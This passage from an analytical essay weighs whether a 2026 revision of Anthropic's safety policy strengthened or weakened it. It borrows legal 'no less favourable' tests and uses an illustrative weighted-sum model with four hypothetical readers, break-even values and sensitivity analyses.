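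### The same revision under each test

An AI developer might drop a requirement to secure its most capable models against theft by states, and start publishing a quarterly risk report. None of these legal tests applies to such a revision, but a reader could use their reasoning to judge it.

| Test | Result for the revision | Result if the changes can't be compared |
|---|---|---|
| Term by term | Weaker on security, stronger on reporting, no net verdict | Same, since nothing is offset |
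| Subject group | Fails on security if the two are separate groups | Old text stands |
| Better off overall | Probably fails | Fails |
| GATT | Depends on a study of each measure | No rule stated |

Under the equal pay approach, the remedy would be to restore the security requirement and keep the reports. An outsider can check whether one clause has survived far more easily than whether a package is as good as the old one, which is the advantage the European court valued. But a reader who applied this approach to every revision would expect the developer to keep the strictest version of each clause forever, and the developer might then hesitate to add anything. Something like the employer's defence would help by letting a developer justify dropping a clause, for example by showing that a better safeguard had made it redundant.

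Under the German grouping method, the two changes would probably fall into separate groups, because a reader can judge a security requirement without knowing what the developer publishes. This is less clear if the reports mainly describe how well the developer protects its models. A reader who put both changes in one group would probably find the result ambivalent, and the old text would stand. A default can also favour the newer text, as it did when the technician lost because the rule favours the collective agreement, which was newer in his case. For a safety framework, the old text seems the better default because the developer is asking for the change.

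The Australian test would put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the revision is an improvement. The value of public reports, like that of blood donor leave, depends on whether anyone uses them. The old security requirement may also be contingent, if no model has yet reached the threshold that triggers it, so a fair reader would discount both. The requirement that each person be better off is harder to meet, because that is difficult to claim for the victims of an attack with a stolen model. The developer could respond by promising to keep the old security standard for any model that its own report rates as dangerous, which would be similar to the promise the Commission invited from Coles.

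Weighting safeguards by past events would work badly, as weighting tariffs by past trade sometimes does. If no state has yet stolen a model from the developer, the security requirement would get no weight, just as a tariff high enough to stop all imports gets none. Examiners would have to use the GATT alternative and assess each measure. The revision would pass if they thought protection had stayed the same overall, because a customs union's barriers only have to be no higher than before, whereas an Australian employment agreement has to leave employees better off.

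### What a safety framework lacks

Lawmakers wrote these tests to protect particular people, such as women on lower pay, shift workers or exporters outside a customs union. Those people can usually say what they stand to lose, and someone can bring a complaint for them. A framework mainly protects members of the public who have no contract with the developer and may never hear about the revision. Nobody has settled how to divide the public into the equivalent of individual employees. The result could depend on the division, because people worried about stolen models might want different clauses from people worried about an accident inside the company.

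An old AI safety framework is also a weaker baseline. Coles couldn't rewrite the award, and the technician's employer needed a union's consent to change its collective agreements, but an AI developer usually wrote both the old framework and the new one. A vague old framework therefore makes almost any replacement look like progress. The German court could leave the choice between jobs and money to bargaining parties with opposed interests, but a voluntary framework has no such parties.

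The two settings also differ in who decides. The Fair Work Commission heard evidence from both sides and rejected the consultant's figures. A reader of a safety framework can't demand the equivalent of rosters, and the developer can redact the evidence. The laws on AI frameworks described earlier don't fill this gap, because they don't require approval for a revision.

A common unit helped less in these cases than one might expect. In *Hart*, the two sides' wage calculations differed only slightly, and they mainly disagreed about benefits that had no price. Most clauses in a safety framework have no price either, and no court will decide whether to accept a reader's estimates of their value.

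## One change list, several weightings, opposite verdicts

Two people can agree on what changed in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, combine the changes with the same formula and still reach opposite verdicts. A worked example with six of the changes shows how. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how binding a pause commitment is or how much harm a Risk Report prevents, and another reader could defend quite different values.

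### The net value of six changes

| Change | Direction | *b* | *s* | *t* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Gain | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | +2.7 |
| Roadmap | Gain | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Sabotage category | Gain | 0.5 | 5 | *t* | +2.5*t* |
| Pause commitment | Loss | *b*₁ | 10 | *t* | −10*b*₁*t* |
| Security Level 4 | Loss | *b*₂ | 8 | *t* | −8*b*₂*t* |
| Affirmative case | Loss | 0.7 | 6 | *t* | −4.2*t* |

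"Security Level 4" stands here for the old requirement to protect models against theft by states, which version 2.2 called the ASL-4 Security Standard.

The severities are ratios, so a pause commitment that always worked would prevent a little over three times as much harm as reports that always worked. Even readers who doubt the pause give the affirmative case a *b* of 0.7, because a company gives up much less by writing a safety argument than by holding back a model. The 0.9 for Risk Reports is generous, since Anthropic had already published similar documents without this rule.

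The Roadmap's *b* is low because Anthropic might have pursued many of the goals anyway, though success was uncertain for the one it finished early. In February, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could build an internal method for finding jailbreaks as good as all its bug-bounty participants together. To judge the result, it compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

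Adding the contributions gives:

*N* = 2.7 + 1.2 + 2.5*t* − 10*b*₁*t* − 8*b*₂*t* − 4.2*t*

*N* = 3.9 − *t*(10*b*₁ + 8*b*₂ + 1.7)

The 3.9 comes from the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, which apply from the first day. Everything in the bracket depends on the trigger. The 1.7 is what remains of the affirmative case after the sabotage category offsets part of it. Because the bracket is always positive, the more likely a reader thinks the trigger is, the less favourably they will judge the revision.

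### Four readers

Suppose *t* covers the two years after the revision. Anna and Ben think Anthropic's old promises were fairly firm, while Clara and David think they were weak. Anna and Clara put the chance of the trigger at 50 per cent, and Ben and David at 30 per cent.

| Reader | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *t* | Net | Verdict | Break-even *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.85 | Weaker | 0.34 |
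| Ben | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.45 | Stronger | 0.34 |
| Clara | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +1.35 | Stronger | 0.76 |
| David | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +2.37 | Stronger | 0.76 |

For Anna, the bracket is 5 + 4.8 + 1.7 = 11.5. Half of that is 5.75, which is 1.85 more than 3.9. The break-even *t* is 3.9 divided by the bracket, which is 3.9 / 11.5 ≈ 0.34 for Anna and Ben, and 3.9 / 5.1 ≈ 0.76 for Clara and David.

These break-even values are easier to judge as waiting times. If the trigger arrives at a constant rate and nobody amends the clauses first, a 34 per cent chance over two years means an average wait of about five years, and a 76 per cent chance means about 17 months. Someone who trusted the old promises should therefore call the revision a weakening if they expected the trigger within about five years, while someone who didn't trust them should do so only if they expected it within about 17 months.

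The verdict is negative only if the promises were firm and the trigger was close. Anna and Ben therefore reach different verdicts because of timing, and Anna and Clara because of how firm the promises were. Timing doesn't change the verdict between Clara and David, nor does firmness between Ben and David.

The disagreement about firmness changes the net more than the other disagreement does. Switching from Anna's values to Clara's raises the net by 3.2, while switching to Ben's raises it by 2.3. Most of the 3.2 comes from the pause. If Anna lowers only *b*₁ to 0.1, her net becomes +0.15. If she lowers only *b*₂ to 0.3, it is still −0.65. At *t* = 0.5, then, the readers disagree mainly about whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause.

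Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 bears on that dispute, because *b* depends on what a developer does without the clause. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had delayed its next model, paused general releases and held back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to work on security, and that they had found and fixed over 18,000 issues in internal systems. He promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. No clause required any of this, so a promise to pause would have added less than Anna assumed, at least for a pause of a few weeks.

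In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, while he recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. The company seems willing to slow down much less on its own than it thinks everyone should slow down together. A binding promise could therefore change its conduct, but the gap also suggests that Anthropic would have amended a promise that required the longer pause.

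If this evidence leads Anna to lower *b*₁ from 0.5 to 0.3, her net is −0.85. She would have to lower *b*₁ to 0.13 to reverse her verdict.

### David's verdict after November 2026

David's February verdict was the most favourable of the four, so it is the one to test against Anthropic's 10 November announcement that it had met its threshold for automated research. His *b* values stay the same, as does his *t* of 0.3 for the pause and the sabotage category.

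| *t* = 1 for | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clause (February) | 4.65 | 2.28 | +2.37 |
| Affirmative case | 4.65 | 5.22 | −0.57 |
| Affirmative case and Security Level 4 | 4.65 | 6.90 | −2.25 |

The old text supports −2.25, because Anthropic's higher research threshold, AI R&D-5, called for ASL-4 security and probably an affirmative case. The −0.57 fits the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, which required no security beyond ASL-3.

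The old and new definitions of the higher threshold differ, so a reader may doubt that the November determination would have met AI R&D-5. That reader should probably fall back on −0.57 rather than +2.37, because Anthropic had already found in February that the lower threshold was hard to rule out. David could have noticed this at the time. He gave all four conditional clauses the same *t* as a shortcut, but the trigger for the affirmative case was the closest to being met. Keeping his other February values, his verdict turns negative once the *t* for that clause alone passes 0.86.

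He might object that the other two conditional clauses have also come closer to applying. Without ASL-4 security, the old pause commitment would also have applied. The sabotage category covers AI systems that a major AI company uses extensively in its own work, which arguably describes Claude at Anthropic. If *t* is 1 for everything, his net is 3.9 − 5.1, or −1.20.

A better defence of David's verdict is that −2.25 depends on assuming Anthropic would otherwise have left both old clauses alone until November. At a rate of one loosening amendment a year, each clause had only a 49 per cent chance of surviving that long. With a *t* of 0.49 for both clauses, his net is +1.12. The net turns negative only if he gives them at least a 66 per cent chance of surviving, which means expecting no more than one such amendment about every 20 months.

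But David must then apply the same discount to the gains. If Anthropic is just as likely to drop Risk Reports and the Roadmap, it will keep them for about 43 per cent of the two years on average. Their value falls from 3.9 to about 1.7, and the net is −1.10. David can defend a positive verdict only by treating the new duties as more durable than the old ones. That may be right, since publishing a report rarely costs as much as a security overhaul, but it is a further assumption that he would have to argue for.

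### How severe is the problem that Risk Reports address?

Risk Reports are the largest gain for every reader, and their severity is the hardest to estimate. The table changes only that severity and keeps the February values for everything else.

| Reader | *s* = 1 | *s* = 3 | *s* = 6 | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −3.65 | −1.85 | +0.85 | 5.1 |
| Ben | −1.35 | +0.45 | +3.15 | 2.5 |
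| Clara | −0.45 | +1.35 | +4.05 | 1.5 |
| David | +0.57 | +2.37 | +5.07 | 0.4 |

Three of the four readers call the revision a weakening at a severity of 1, but all four call it a strengthening at 6, including Anna, who trusted the old promises and expected to need them soon. A sixfold range is not extreme for a reporting rule, because the rule's value depends so much on whether anyone acts on the reports.

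Mowshowitz values the reports but still rejects the revision. He lists them among the new soft commitments that seem to matter most, along with the Roadmap and the points where the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a decision. In the table's terms, he must either give the reports a modest severity or give the losses more weight than Anna does.

### Other rules on the same list

| Rule | Anna | Ben | Clara | David |
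|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Counting | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Worst change | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Domain by domain | No net verdict | No net verdict | No net verdict | No net verdict |

Counting gives three gains and three losses, but the tie depends on which six changes are on the list. Adding the veto for the board and the Trust would make it four gains to three losses. The veto matters less in the weighted sum. If it has a *b* of 0.3 and a severity of 6, it adds 0.9 at *t* = 0.5, only about half of Anna's deficit.

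Under the worst-change rule, everyone concludes that the policy became weaker, because any loss is enough. A variation takes the verdict from the single largest entry, whether gain or loss. Anna's largest entry is the gain of 2.7 for Risk Reports, ahead of 2.5 for the pause, so under this variation she would conclude that the policy became stronger, even though her three losses add up to 7.0.

To apply a domain-by-domain rule, a reader can sort the six changes into four groups.

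| Domain | Changes | Anna | David | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and planning | Risk Reports, Roadmap | +3.9 | +3.9 | Stronger |
| Misaligned models | Sabotage category, affirmative case | −0.85 | −0.51 | Weaker |
| Theft by states | Security Level 4 | −2.4 | −0.72 | Weaker |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Pause commitment | −2.5 | −0.3 | Weaker |

All four readers agree on whether each group of changes made Anthropic's policy stronger or weaker, although some of their totals are positive and others negative. Anna and David could write a joint statement that the policy became stronger on reporting and planning and weaker in the other three groups, and they would disagree only on the net verdict.

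The agreement depends partly on the grouping. Risk Reports also deal with misaligned models, so some of their 2.7 belongs in that group. Moving 0.85 there, just under a third, brings Anna's figure for misaligned models to zero, and moving 0.51 does the same for David. The results for theft and pausing depend less on the grouping, because each of those groups contains a removal and nothing to offset it, though a reader could move part of the reports' value there too.

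### Three tests of a verdict

Research on composite indices and decisions with several criteria offers ways to check whether a verdict depends on a narrow choice of weights.

The most common approach is to try many weightings and record how often each result comes up. The OECD handbook recommends this kind of uncertainty analysis for any index, and decision analysts have a version called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. The analyst sets a range for each uncertain value, draws values at random from the ranges, computes the result and repeats the process thousands of times. With only three uncertain values, the analyst can use calculus to find the share of draws that would produce each result, without sampling. In the next table, *b*₁ ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and *b*₂ from 0.3 to 0.6, with every value in a range equally likely.

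| Range of *t* | Share of weightings with a positive net | Share with a negative net |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 26% | 74% |

The middle row uses the four readers' own ranges. Drawing *b*₁ and *b*₂ independently is a little unrealistic, because anyone who doubts one promise probably doubts the other. If the two rise and fall together, the positive share drops from 78 per cent to 74, a small change compared with the effect of the range for *t*. A supporter of the revision could quote 89 per cent and a critic 26, both from correct calculations, so a share is of little use without the ranges behind it.

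A second test is whether the result holds under the most favourable weights the developer could claim. Index researchers call these benefit-of-the-doubt weights, and Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge used them. Each country in an index gets the weights that give it the highest score, so the weighting can't explain a low score. For a safety framework, the developer chooses weights from the permitted ranges. If the net is still negative, the revision weakened the framework under every weighting in those ranges. The same test works for a claim of strengthening, except that a critic chooses the least favourable weights.

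The permitted ranges have to exclude zero, or a developer could give every loss no weight. Index researchers usually set a minimum for each weight for this reason. Anthropic presented the rewrite mainly as a gain in transparency and accountability, which suggests high values for reports. It also argued in the policy that the world may become less safe if one developer pauses while others continue. On that view, the pause commitment had zero or negative value, so removing it did no harm. A reader can allow Anthropic a low *b*₁ without agreeing that removing the commitment was an improvement.

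Within the four readers' ranges, David's February values are the most favourable, giving +2.37, and Anna's are the least favourable, giving −1.85. So neither side could claim in February that its verdict held under every weighting in those ranges.

After November, the test seems to give a stronger result. With *t* at 1 for both the affirmative case and Security Level 4, even David's values give −2.25. Setting *b*₁ to zero raises this only to −1.95, and *b*₂ would then also have to fall to about 0.06 before the net turned positive. Karnofsky's view that state-level security was unachievable without something like a pause gives some support for a low *b*₂, but hardly for one as low as 0.06.

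This apparent robustness depends on a number that all four readers assumed. With David's other values unchanged, the net is positive if the affirmative case has a *b* below 0.33 instead of 0.7. A reader could argue for a value that low, because Anthropic promised an affirmative case at the lower threshold but only said that it expected to require one at the higher. So the developer's most favourable weights have to include favourable values for every entry, even those nobody has disputed yet.

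The third test is to find the smallest change that reverses the verdict. Cost-benefit analysts call the value at which the verdict reverses a switching value, which is the same as a break-even value. The table starts from the February values and changes one number at a time.

| Number changed | Anna | Ben | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 0.5 to 0.34 | 0.3 to 0.34 | 0.5 to 0.76 | 0.3 to 0.76 |
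| *b*₁ | 0.5 to 0.13 | 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.1 to 0.37 | 0.1 to 0.89 |
| *b*₂ | 0.6 to 0.14 | 0.6 to 0.79 | 0.3 to 0.64 | No possible value |
| Severity of Risk Reports | 3 to 5.1 | 3 to 2.5 | 3 to 1.5 | 3 to 0.4 |

Ben's verdict is too fragile to rely on, because raising *t* from 30 to 34 per cent reverses it and nobody can forecast AI research that accurately. Anna's is sturdier, and David's is the sturdiest as long as he treats the four conditional clauses alike. Evidence about timing would change Anna's mind most easily, since she would have to cut *t* by only about a third to reverse her verdict, but *b*₁ or *b*₂ by about three quarters.

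Testing one number at a time makes verdicts look more robust than they are. Ben's verdict also turns negative if *t* rises only to 0.32 and the severity of Risk Reports falls only to 2.7 at the same time. Nor can a reader tell from a switching value whether something is missing from the list. For example, Mowshowitz argues that breaking the old promises made later coordination harder, both between Anthropic and others and between AI companies and governments. That harm would come from the act of revising, so its *t* is 1. A harm of 0.45 on this scale would cancel Ben's gain, and one of 1.35 would cancel Clara's. A reader judging only the text may leave this harm out, but should say so.

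### Fixing the weights before the revision

The break-even values also show how easily someone could work backwards from a conclusion. Anna could defend Anthropic by raising the severity of Risk Reports from 3 to 6 and saying that transparency matters more than people think. Ben could turn his +0.45 into a criticism by cutting the same number to 2. Both new values are defensible, and an outsider can't tell whether a reader chose them before or after seeing the result. Even the reader may not know, because someone angry about the lost pause will probably find it natural to rate pauses highly.

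Clinical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering a trial's main outcome before they collect the data. A reader of safety frameworks could do something similar. In January 2026, for instance, the text of version 2.2 was public, so anyone could have written down a *b*, *s* and *t* for each of its major clauses. A reader who had given the pause commitment a *b* of 0.5 then could not have claimed in February that it had always been worthless without contradicting that score.

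Nobody outside Anthropic could have valued a new clause like the Roadmap before it existed, but readers can value types of clause in advance. Suppose all four readers had agreed in January that a regular public report on overall risk has a fifth to a half of the severity of a pause commitment, or 2 to 5 on this scale. Anna's net would then be entirely negative, from −2.75 to −0.05, and Clara's and David's would be entirely positive. Ben's would range from −0.45 to +2.25, so he would have to report no verdict.

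Another method is to hide which version each clause comes from. A colleague could copy the main clauses of both versions onto separate sheets, remove the dates and shuffle the sheets before the reader sets any values. This would work poorly for a famous clause such as the pause commitment, but better for the less familiar rules on assessment and reporting.

Readers who fix a weight should still revise it when they learn something relevant. The November determination is evidence about *t*, and Anthropic's voluntary delay is evidence about *b*₁, so ignoring both to stay consistent would be a mistake. Readers should keep a dated record of their revisions. David can then report +2.37 for February and a different figure for November, and anyone can see that he changed *t* because of an event in between. Williams and Freund became more positive about version 3.0 after studying it closely, which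 may well have been good judgement. If they had published their weights beforehand, others could have seen which weights changed.

If a well-known reviewer publishes its weights in advance, a developer can design its next revision to score well, for example by adding several reports that take little work to write but carry a high weight. The reviewer could avoid this by leaving the weights with a third party until the revision comes out.

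### The objection that the numbers are too precise

Someone might object that these calculations lend false authority to guesses. The inputs have one significant figure at most, and several are little more than impressions, but the results come out to two decimal places. Ben's losses add up to 4.2 and his net is 0.45, so an error of 11 per cent in the losses would cancel his verdict, and nobody could estimate them that closely. A figure such as −2.25 is also short enough for a headline, so people may repeat it without the ranges and assumptions behind it, as though someone had measured it.

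The objection is right about the decimals, and it applies fairly to a reader who publishes only a net score. It is a weaker argument against using numbers at all. A critic who says that losing the pause outweighs the new reports has compared the size of the two changes, with or without figures, and others can't check that comparison unless the critic writes it out.

Arithmetic can also expose mistakes that are hard to see in prose. Mowshowitz discounts the new promises because Anthropic can change them at any time, but the same was true of the old ones. If a reader halves every *b*, the net halves too, from −1.85 to about −0.93 for Anna and from +1.35 to about +0.68 for Clara. A discount that applies equally to all six changes can't alter anyone's verdict. To use Anthropic's freedom to change its promises as evidence that the revision is a weakening, a reader has to argue that the new promises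 are easier to abandon than the old ones were.

A reader can keep that advantage without publishing the decimals by stating each verdict's conditions in words. For the six changes on the February values, the reader might write that the revision weakened the policy if the pause promise had an even chance of changing what Anthropic did, the security promise had a slightly better chance, and the trigger was less than about five years away. If the chances were instead one in ten and three in ten, the revision strengthened the policy unless the trigger was less than about a year and a half away.
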